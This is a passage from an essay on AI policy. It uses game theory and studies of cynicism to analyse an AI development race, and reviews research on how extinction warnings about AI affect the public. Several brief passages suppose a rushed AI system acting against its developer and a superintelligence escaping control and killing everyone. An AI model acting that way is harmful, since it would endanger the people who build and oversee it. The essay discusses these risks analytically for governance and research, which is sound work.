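A cynic might answer that experiments are artificial and that he knows better from experience, and many people would believe him. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019), in *The cynical genius illusion*, described a cynic and an idealist to 195 Americans and asked which would do better at various tasks. On average, they chose the cynic for 70 percent of the intellectual tasks, such as solving a maths problem, but for only 6 percent of the social ones, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. When a second study described the other person's views as "positive" instead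 of "idealistic", the cynic was chosen for only 56 percent of the intellectual tasks.

People who do better on tests of ability tend to be less cynical, but the relationship is weak. Among 9,197 German adults, cynicism had a correlation of −0.25 with scores on tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics, science and computing. This means that the scores account for about 6 percent of the variation in cynicism, so many people who score well are still cynical. Among about 200,000 people in 30 countries, the average correlations between cynicism and measures of education and skill ran from −0.14 to −0.19. The cause is also uncertain, because able people may be less cynical simply because they live in safer places and are treated better.

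A belief can be common among people who are bad at maths and still be true. Stavrova and Ehlebracht's comparison between countries is more useful for judging cynicism. In Denmark, where courts are reliable and corruption is rare, the correlations between cynicism and ability ran from −0.19 to −0.33, but in Russia they were close to zero. Capable people were more cynical in countries with weak law and corrupt officials, while the least capable were about equally cynical everywhere. So cynicism is sometimes a reasonable response to one's surroundings. Rival states have no shared court that could make them keep a promise about AI, so in that respect their situation is more like Russia's than Denmark's.

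### Guessing what others would do

Conditional cooperators decide what to do partly by guessing what others will do, so a society of them can fail to cooperate because its members guess too low. In the largest test of such guesses, Gallup interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022 whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine percent said yes. When asked how many people in their country would do so, respondents guessed 43 percent on average, and the average guess was below the share who said yes in every country.

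People can say yes to an interviewer without paying anything, so those who guessed 43 percent may have been predicting how many others would actually pay. In an American sample, people who said yes gave 43 percent more to a climate charity than those who said no. The answers are therefore some evidence of willingness to pay, but they don't prove that 69 percent would pay every month.

People who expected more of others were also more willing to give, and each extra percentage point in the guess went with 0.46 points more willingness. This may just be because willing people assume that others are like them. If higher expectations instead caused all of the extra willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in the United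 States that could separate the two explanations. Their respondents greatly underestimated how many Americans try to fight global warming and think others should. Learning the true figures made people more willing to act.

Correcting people's pessimism about others doesn't always make them more cooperative. *Correcting misperceptions about support for social distancing to combat COVID-19* reports an experiment in which randomly selected people learned that more of their neighbours supported social distancing than they had thought. Experts expected this to increase distancing, but its average effect was close to zero. One possible reason is that going out is safer when everyone else stays at home. Good news about others can encourage people to do their share, but it can also encourage them to leave the work to others.

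Support for regulating AI is strong, though nobody appears to have measured whether people misjudge one another's support. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), citizens of seven countries strongly favoured regulation and tended to prefer international to national rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 79 percent would require AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use. In a poll in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65 percent preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models and 22 percent preferred voluntary review, though the institute campaigns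 on AI safety.

People may underestimate this support. Guesses about public opinion can lag behind actual opinion, especially when opinion has changed quickly and the law hasn't caught up. Leaders can misjudge it too. In surveys about climate policy, American political elites made much the same mistake as the American and Chinese publics. But this is only an argument by analogy, and supporting a law is a much smaller sacrifice for a respondent than giving up 1 percent of her income.

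Many people who want rules also doubt that anyone will enforce them well. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of surveys from around the world, found little willingness to leave the job to either technology companies or governments alone. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44 percent of Americans had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 47 percent had little or none. With a Republican in the White House, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the country to do so (Pew Research Center, 2025), which suggests that much of the distrust is ordinary politics. Far fewer Americans trusted China, which any worldwide agreement would have to include.

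### How distrust can start a race

People who expect others not to cooperate may not cooperate themselves, even if they would all like to. Suppose two developers must each choose whether to show restraint or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for the developer choosing.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
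| **I restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **I race** | 3 | 2 |

Both developers like mutual restraint best. Racing alone has a payoff of only 3, perhaps because a rushed system could act against its developer. The worst outcome for a developer is to hold back while the other races.

Let q be the probability, in one developer's opinion, that her rival will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4q to her on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Restraint is better when

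4q > 3q + 2(1 − q),

which simplifies to q > 2/3. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will.

Now suppose each developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other will hold back. Restraint is then worth 2 on average and racing 2.5, so both race and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Each sees the other racing and concludes that distrust was justified. Yet neither was greedy or lying about wanting to slow down, and they would have got the better result if each had known what the other wanted.

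Something similar can happen between ordinary people. Olga Stavrova, Daniel Ehlebracht and Kathleen Vohs ran six studies on how people become cynics and, as Quartz reported, describe a vicious cycle. People who feel disrespected grow more cynical, and cynics tend to treat others with less respect, which gives those others a reason to become cynical too.

More developers make the problem worse. If there are six, and a single racer can spoil restraint for the rest, each needs to believe with a probability above 2/3 that all five others will hold back. If she judges them independently, she has to be more than 92 percent sure of each one, so even 90 percent confidence, which most people would consider a lot of trust, would not be enough.

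### When trust is not enough

Change one number in the table. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner can expect enormous profits or military power, racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) on average. Restraint would then be better only if

4q > 5q + 2(1 − q),

or q > 2, and no probability is greater than 1. Racing is better if the rival restrains (5 against 4) and also if he races (2 against 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still be better off with mutual restraint than with a race, but no amount of trust will get them there. Being certain that the rival will hold back only makes it certain that racing will pay.

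A penalty can change that. If somebody fines a lone racer 2, racing alone is worth 3 again, which brings back the first game. The developers still have to trust each other, since restraint is again the better choice only when q is above 2/3. With a penalty of f, the condition becomes

q > 2/(1 + f).

A penalty of 1 is therefore useless, a penalty of 3 lowers the trust required to 50 percent, and a penalty of 7 lowers it to 25 percent. These figures assume that everyone who cheats is penalized. If inspectors catch only half of them, the penalty must be 4 to have the effect of 2.

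Penalties that apply to every developer that races can do still more. With a fine of 3 for racing, a developer gets 2 from racing if its rival restrains itself and −1 if its rival races, while restraint yields 4 and 0 respectively. Restraint is now better in both cases, so neither developer needs to trust the other, though both need to trust whoever collects the fines.

Inspection can help even without a fine. If a developer who holds back in the first game would learn that her rival was racing early enough to start racing herself, she could recover most of the lost ground. Her payoff from being let down would rise from 0 to 1.5, and restraint would be better once q is above 1/3, which is half the trust she needed before. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same early warning wouldn't be enough unless it also reduced what the cheat could gain.

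In these models, trust is enough for rivals to cooperate when both already prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. Verification reduces how much trust they need, and enforcement counters the temptation to win alone. Cynics and optimists often talk as if trust were the only issue.

### Which game is the AI race?

Whether a selfish developer would cooperate depends on what she thinks would happen if she won the race. Suppose a superintelligence under her control would be worth 8 to her, mutual restraint 4 and a catastrophe 0. If r is her estimate of the chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 8(1 − r). At a risk of 10 percent, that is 7.2, more than restraint is worth, and she is in a prisoner's dilemma. At 60 percent, it is 3.2, less than restraint is worth, and she is in an assurance game. People who argue about whether companies are too selfish to slow down can therefore actually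 be disagreeing about how dangerous the technology is.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, including whoever builds it. They therefore think that winning the race to build it would be worth nothing, and that even a perfectly selfish government would want to stop if it believed them. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the main reason for racing is also a reason not to. If superintelligence would give one country decisive power over the others, racing risks war with rivals desperate to prevent this, as well as loss of control over the AI. They therefore think the race between states is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

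On the other side, Amodei fears that authoritarian powers would get ahead if democracies stopped, and the founders of Mechanize think the rewards of automation are so large that somebody will always pursue them. Both views make more sense if the winner can expect to keep control of what it builds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, accepts that the temptation to win is strong but expects states to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance. The threat of sabotage would deter a lone racer as a penalty would, without requiring a treaty. That would depend on rivals noticing in time, the sabotage working, and neither side mistaking an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance.

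If these models are roughly right, pessimism about AI can make cooperation easier, provided both sides share it. A developer who thinks the danger is slight will race whatever she expects her rival to do. If the rival is frightened and would prefer to stop, but knows that she won't, his best choice is to race too, because his payoff is then 2 instead of 0. One overconfident company can therefore lead more cautious ones to race, even if all of them are equally selfish or equally kind.

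The race within a single country is also an easier problem than the race between countries. A government can fine or shut down a company that breaks the rules, so it could get American developers out of a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can do that to the United States or China. The voluntary pauses and agreements of 2026 have been too short or too loose to show which game the two countries think they are playing. Lifland proposes that America pause first and then negotiate, which would be one way to find out. This makes good sense in an assurance game, where the pause might persuade China that restraint is safe. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would do best to take advantage of the pause, so America would need some means of enforcement before it could safely hold back for long.

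### From villages to superpowers

Half the students in Zurich were conditional cooperators, but that is poor evidence that half of all companies or states would be. The students earned about $21 each and decided only for themselves, while an AI executive answers to shareholders, and a president to voters and generals. Psychologists have also repeatedly found that two groups playing a prisoner's dilemma against each other compete harder than two individuals do, partly because each group expects the other to be greedy.

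The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied cooperation among people whose livelihoods depended on it. One case in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishermen used to quarrel, sometimes violently, over the best places to fish. In the 1970s they worked out a rota. They drew lots every September for starting places, and each day every boat moved to the next place, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. If someone took a good spot out of turn, the fisherman whose turn it was would find him there that morning and object.

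This is a serious problem for the cynic, because the system worked partly through self-interest. By guarding his own turn, each fisherman enforced the rules for everyone. Many of the lasting arrangements Ostrom found had similar features. Users helped make the rules, they or people answerable to them kept watch, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. She also described failures, including other Turkish fisheries with more boats and owners who had less in common.

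Ostrom's successful cases were mostly local, and the largest involved about 15,000 people. There are fewer frontier AI developers than fishermen in a typical fishing village, which should make cooperation easier. But the fishermen at Alanya could see one another's boats, while a developer can train a model in secret on another continent. If a fisherman cheated, the others lost a day's catch and could fix the problem the next morning. The first serious violation of an agreement on superintelligence might end the agreement and kill the people who signed it.

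### What to do about a rival nobody trusts

Distrust is sometimes correct, as the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme showed. The convention against those weapons relied entirely on trust, but the treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987 to abolish their medium-range land-based missiles relied on it far less. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, 2,692 in all, and for 13 years they were stationed outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out. Reagan often described this approach with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify." The treaty lasted three decades between governments that seldom thought well of each other, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

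Cynics could be very useful to anyone designing such a treaty for AI, because they are good at imagining how people would cheat, for example by hiding a data centre, splitting one training run between several smaller sites, or claiming that their chips were forecasting the weather. The designers could then decide what inspectors should check, such as chip sales, electricity use or records of what the chips have been computing, and include protections for employees who report violations. These checks would stop working if dangerous AI needed only cheap, common hardware, though the cause would be the technology rather than human selfishness.

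## Do warnings of catastrophe lead people to act or to give up?

A treaty on AI would need governments that want one, and many campaigners try to create that demand by warning that AI could kill everyone. The woman in the earlier example who published her 82 percent forecast might have frightened her readers into demanding a treaty or led them to give up on one. Psychologists have studied such reactions for decades, mostly with warnings about disease, smoking and dangerous driving. Experiments on warnings about AI are recent and mostly measure people's beliefs, which can be a poor guide to their actions.

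### Threat and efficacy

The best-known theory of how people respond to frightening messages is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, she combined earlier theories and brought the emotion of fear back into them.

In Witte's model, a person who hears a warning first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message. If it frightens her, she then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether she or her group could carry it out.

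If someone frightened by a warning thinks she can do something useful, she does it. Witte called this danger control. If she doesn't think so, she tries to get rid of the fear instead. She may stop reading, change the subject or decide that the experts are exaggerating. This is fear control, and *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages about heavy drinking, describes it as a kind of resistance to the message.

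Witte and her colleagues later designed a questionnaire that gives people a score for efficacy and a score for threat. Researchers subtract the threat score from the efficacy score, and expect danger control if the result is positive and fear control if it is negative. In an invented example, a man scores 3 for efficacy and 2 for threat, which gives +1. He then watches a frightening documentary that raises his threat score to 5 but leaves his efficacy score at 3, which gives −2. The model predicts that he will now avoid the subject, even though he takes the danger more seriously than before.

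Fatalists about AI have no sense of efficacy, so on this model frightening them further should only make them avoid the subject. Other people may find it hard to feel effective too. Smokers can protect themselves by quitting, but nobody can protect themselves from a superintelligence by changing their habits. A citizen can easily write to their member of parliament, but the letter will achieve little unless many others write as well. Citizens' sense of efficacy therefore depends partly on what they expect of other people, and distrust of others can discourage them from acting, much as it can push developers into a race.

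### Fear in health campaigns

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total. The studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour in people who saw a frightening message and in a comparison group. On average, the messages moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to put about 61 percent of them above the comparison group's average.

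Tannenbaum and colleagues tested two versions of the claim that frightening messages need to assure people that they can do something useful. The strong version is that a message without this assurance backfires, and the weak version is that it merely works less well. The data supported only the weak version, and the researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

This counts against the claim that talk of doom generally paralyses people. But a message that doesn't mention what people can do is different from one that says they can do nothing. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung knows he could stop smoking, even if the poster doesn't mention it. Someone who reads that AI will kill everyone and that nobody can prevent it has been told there is no remedy. Health campaigns have no reason to tell people this, so their record is much better evidence about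 pessimistic messages than about fatalistic ones.

Frightening messages also worked better when they recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a lasting change, such as exercising regularly. If the same holds for AI, warnings should be better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them in a campaign for years.

Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, pointed out that the studies compared people who had seen more frightening material with people who had seen less frightening material, not necessarily frightened people with calm ones. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports that she advised against relying on fear alone, because teaching people the skills they need will usually work better. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a dispute going back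 at least to the 1960s, in which critics hold that fear makes people defensive and helps only in very rare cases.

The question is hard to answer partly because researchers often measure only attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and made people more inclined to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart about tetanus did not make people more likely to get the vaccine.

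Fear may also affect behaviour indirectly. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses the theory that emotions mainly teach people lessons for later. A driver who frightens himself by overtaking on a bend may decide never to do it again. Nobody can learn about extinction from a personal near miss, so any such lesson would have to come from smaller AI accidents.

### Gloom about the climate

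Climate change is more like AI risk than smoking is, because no one can stop it alone. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported two experiments on dire messages about global warming. People who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical of global warming after reading an article that ended with terrible consequences, but not after reading one that ended with possible solutions. The result fits Witte's model well, but fewer than 150 people took part.

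Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and their colleagues published a far larger test in 2024, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They compared 11 ways of encouraging people to care about the climate. One was to make people feel bad by showing them what climate change is doing and could do. This increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 percent, more than any other method.

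Participants could also work through pages of numbers, looking for particular combinations, and the researchers would pay to plant a real tree for each page they finished. None of the 11 methods got people to plant more trees, and several led them to plant fewer. People who had just done a climate exercise may simply have had less patience left for a dull task.

Gloomy messages made people more willing, by their own account, to talk about the climate, but did not make them work harder to protect it. This doesn't show that the messages made them despair, since the more hopeful methods didn't lead people to plant more trees either.

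### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading false information or treating some groups unfairly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Two experiments were in the United States, and one was split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

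The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as somewhat more capable of causing those harms. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

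One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four of those would look significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance alone. After they adjusted for this, the result was just short of significant, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Chance is therefore the most likely explanation, although only the second experiment included British participants.

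This is good evidence about what people believe just after reading a few headlines. Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether participants would support and sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article reports only the beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the headlines made anyone more willing to act.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more personal warning might have a bigger effect than headlines. In March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections Kestin had collected beforehand, before the audience asked questions. The audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question about extinction before and after the event.

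*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean estimate rose by six points, to about 57 percent, among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, and 61 percent of the respondents didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

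People who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The study had no control group, and Kestin and Soares, who wrote it, had just been on stage. The audience of about 180 was self-selected, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If those 40 left because the argument failed to persuade them, the real change was smaller still.

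For this question, people also had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, so a higher answer doesn't imply fatalism. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose slightly, from 93 to 96 percent, so the audience didn't seem to have concluded that the problem was hopeless. But the survey didn't measure whether people thought any effort to reduce the risk would work, or whether they acted afterwards.

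People who see more danger in AI tend to want more done about it. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in a nationally representative American survey from 2023 that perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI down and for banning some kinds of it. Trust in government also predicted this support, as Witte's model would suggest, since a law seems more useful to someone who trusts the people enforcing it. These are only correlations between opinions.

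### Would it be better to talk about jobs?

Some campaigners who take extinction seriously think it is the wrong thing to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead, and using the resulting public pressure to win rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, independent safety tests introduced to protect teenagers from harmful chatbots could later help catch more dangerous systems.

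A June 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low as a problem compared with war, climate change or unemployment, but 57 percent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. The survey also identified groups who worry about AI and are unusually inclined to vote, protest or sign petitions. These concerns and general habits are self-reported, so they don't show how anyone responds to a warning.

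That October, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked from each set the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

The test measured what people said they would do, and nobody had to sign anything. It also had no group that read nothing, so it can only show how the messages compare with each other. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 percent of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs, 5 percent after reading about extinction and 1 percent after reading nothing. The extinction message would be less effective than the jobs message but would still produce five times as many signatures as no message.

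Another reason for caution is that a message can outperform others in a test and still leave readers feeling that politics has nothing to offer them. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Granulo and colleagues likewise found that reading about AI replacing workers made people less willing to engage politically.

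Trippenbach and colleagues admit that nobody has tested their psychological explanations on AI. The idea that people shut out reminders of death has some support in other fields. But Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions based on it using a collection of 248 studies, 89 of which mentioned death, and the data supported none of the predictions.

Trippenbach and colleagues also want to mobilise the public, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for audiences that campaigns about AI could reach. This gives them a motive to find a message that campaigners can use, but little motive to disparage warnings of extinction, which they say moved them to act.

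A film that Trippenbach and colleagues cite as a success complicates their argument. *The Day After*, an American television drama of 1983, showed nuclear war destroying ordinary towns in Kansas and Missouri. President Reagan, who saw it before it was broadcast, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that everything possible must be done to prevent such a war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was easier to imagine, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many viewers remembered the Second World War. That distinction is reasonable, but it implies that extinction warnings could become more effective as people see more of what AI can do.

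### Jacob Coxon's warning

When Trippenbach and colleagues published their paper in November 2025, they could fairly say that three years of prominent warnings had failed to produce a mass movement. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", had more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million views in two days.

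Politicians responded quickly too. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of models that nobody can control. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

The reaction suggests that talk of extinction doesn't always make the public look away, but it is weaker evidence that such talk makes people act. A view is only a sign of attention, one person can account for several, and some viewers will have thought the post ridiculous. People it drove to despair may have said nothing, so despair would hardly show up in figures like these.

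Coxon's message was much the same as Leike's, so something else must explain why the two were received differently. Lichtenberg points to growing anger about data centres. Polls show that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77 percent of Americans in one survey were worried about their electricity bills. Coxon's readers had also seen a summer of alarming news, including the attack on Hugging Face and the employees' letter about slowing down.

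Lichtenberg's other explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. A cascade can also begin with something as accidental as the time of day somebody posts.

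These explanations are compatible, and each makes it hard to attribute what followed to the warning alone. Coxon may have persuaded some politicians, or he may have given them a chance to say what they already thought voters wanted to hear. A campaigner who used the same words next year could easily get an audience like Sharma's.

### Do catastrophe stories narrow policy?

A warning could do harm by leading governments to neglect other problems, even if it drove no one to despair. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold predictions and very little about the chips, money and politics that any future AI would depend on. They argue that attention is limited, so focusing on one possible future leaves less attention for other things.

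Their examples show that warnings of extinction have reached politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a 2023 speech, and a safety organisation helped draft a Californian bill on catastrophic risks. But California's governor rejected the bill, and the European Union's AI Act deals largely with present harms. Bareis and colleagues also say that the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to the American vice-president helped make existential risk central to American policy. This example is strange because Andreessen dismisses such fears and opposes regulation. The researchers do not measure how much money or attention warnings of extinction have taken from other problems.

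*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results concern individuals and do not show what happens to institutions' agendas and funding. A person can worry about two risks at once more easily than a regulator with 50 staff can investigate both. The argument from limited attention is therefore more convincing for institutions than for the public, but it still needs evidence, such as a record of which investigations a regulator dropped to work on extinction risk.

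Another version of the argument is that talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful and so attracts investment. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares such talk to the tobacco industry's old tactic of sowing doubt, except that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why investment and fear grew together: the release of ChatGPT could have caused both.

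Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) make a different complaint in *The Stories We Govern By*, that stories about AI narrow the policies people consider. They compare three texts: one by MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, a manifesto by Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present injustice. In their view, each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the solution it proposes. They call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic" because it treats catastrophe as almost certain without drastic international action.

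This confuses pessimism with fatalism, since MIRI thinks the action would work. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a better point about MIRI offering only one remedy. A reader who accepts that only a worldwide halt can save humanity, but thinks a halt is impossible, may see no value in smaller measures that would lower the risk a little. Whether many readers reason this way is unknown. Oldenburg and Papyshev studied documents, not readers, and they say it is unclear how such stories reach policymakers.

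### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. Abrams (2026) reports in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that the suspect had earlier told podcast journalists that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams argues that people who expect an apocalypse become more willing to support or commit extreme acts, as some religious and far-right extremists have. She says apocalyptic language about AI "may be worsening" violence against the technology industry, and asks the industry's leaders to keep to the facts.

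Her caution is appropriate, because a single attack isn't enough to establish its cause. Almost everyone who follows the news about AI has heard that it might kill us, so it isn't surprising that the attacker had too. To find out whether warnings make violence more likely, researchers would have to compare people who had heard them with similar people who hadn't, and violence is so rare that they would need a very large number of each. Experiments like Hoes and Gilardi's are too small to rule the effect out. If a warning drove one reader in a million to violence, a study of 10,800 people would have only about a 1 percent chance of including such a person.

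Abrams's advice is also hard to follow for someone whose honest estimate is frightening. A researcher who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of extinction can't make that sound calm without misleading people. She can say that violence is wrong as plainly as she states her estimate, and tell frightened people about lawful things they could do.

### An experiment nobody has run

Experiments so far show that warnings can change what people believe about AI, at least for a few minutes or an evening. Some people claim that warnings paralyse the public, distract governments or cause violence. Others claim the opposite, that frightening people about extinction gets them to act. Both views are partly plausible, but their supporters have relied on arguments and examples and have not measured the effects.

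A fairly simple experiment could settle part of this question. Researchers could give three groups the same warning about AI. They would tell the first group nothing about remedies, the second that an international agreement could greatly reduce the danger, and the third that nothing can stop it. A fourth group would read about something else. A month later, the researchers would invite everyone to write to their representative about AI, and count the letters. If pessimism alone discourages people, the first group should write fewer letters than the fourth. If fatalism is what discourages them, only the third group should write fewer than the fourth.

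Few people accept such invitations, so the groups would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent, the researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group, or about 15,000 in total, which is not much more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

Judging by the health studies, a warning tends to work better when it comes with something people can do about the danger. A campaigner can easily add such advice, provided she believes it herself.

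## Can people act on AI risk without expecting to succeed?

A campaigner who expects AI to end in disaster may not believe her own advice will work. Admitting this may lead some listeners to give up, but hiding it would mislead them. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon described a similar difficulty in teaching climate justice to The Irish Times (2022). She said her students have to know how much danger they are in, but the knowledge might drive them to despair and make them "incapable of action".

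Philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason for holding a belief. An evidential reason bears on whether the belief is true, and a practical reason bears on whether holding it would do any good. Suppose a patient's doctors give her a 10 percent chance of recovery, but she would sleep better if she thought it was 60 percent. Better sleep is a practical reason to believe the higher figure, but it isn't evidence that the figure is correct. Likewise, if pessimism about AI demoralises people, that is a practical reason to avoid it but not evidence that it is mistaken.

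It is hard to believe something for practical reasons alone. If someone offered you a thousand pounds to believe that AI is safe, you couldn't just decide to believe it. You might manage it indirectly, by reading only cheerful articles and avoiding your worried friends, but then you would be less likely to notice if the danger grew.

### The climber and the shipowner

Sometimes believing in success makes it more likely. In an essay in *The Will to Believe* (1897), the American philosopher William James imagines being stuck on a mountain and able to escape only by a terrible leap. He has never jumped so far, so he has no evidence that he can. If he is confident, he may well land safely, but if he hesitates and jumps weakly, he will fall. James thinks he would be wise to believe he can make the jump.

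Suppose a climber makes a jump 80 percent of the time when she is confident and 40 percent of the time when she is doubtful. Either estimate of her chances would be correct if she believed it, so evidence alone doesn't determine which she should adopt. She can choose the one that helps her without believing anything false. She would go beyond the evidence only if she told herself that she was certain to land.

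James was partly answering the English mathematician William Clifford, who had argued in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Clifford describes a shipowner who suspects that his old ship needs repairs but talks himself out of his doubts. He sincerely believes the ship is safe when it sails, and he collects the insurance when it sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford says the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief. An AI executive who convinces himself that a new model is safe, because doubts would delay the launch, is doing much the same thing.

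A citizen's belief about how AI will turn out is more like the shipowner's confidence, which doesn't make his ship any safer, than the climber's, which steadies her legs. If she becomes certain that people will control superintelligence, it won't be any easier to control. Her confidence might encourage her to write to her representative, or it might convince her that she needn't bother. To write the letter, she only has to think that it has some chance of helping, and she can believe that without exaggerating.

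Groups can be more like the climber. James also pointed out that a few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger fears that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone backs him up. If every passenger believed the others would rise with him, they would all rise, and the belief would be true. Two AI developers who would both prefer restraint are in a similar position. But a passenger who wrongly believes the others will follow gets shot when he stands up alone. He would do better to find out first what they are willing to do, which is also the purpose of negotiating a treaty.

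### Hope without optimism

An optimist about AI expects a good outcome, but someone can hope for one she thinks unlikely. McKinnon (2014), in *Climate Change*, says that we hope for a future outcome when we value it, want it for that reason, and believe it is possible given what we know about the world. By this definition, nobody who knows that humans are mortal can hope to live forever. But the woman with the 82 percent forecast can hope for an international agreement on AI, even though she gives it only a 10 percent chance.

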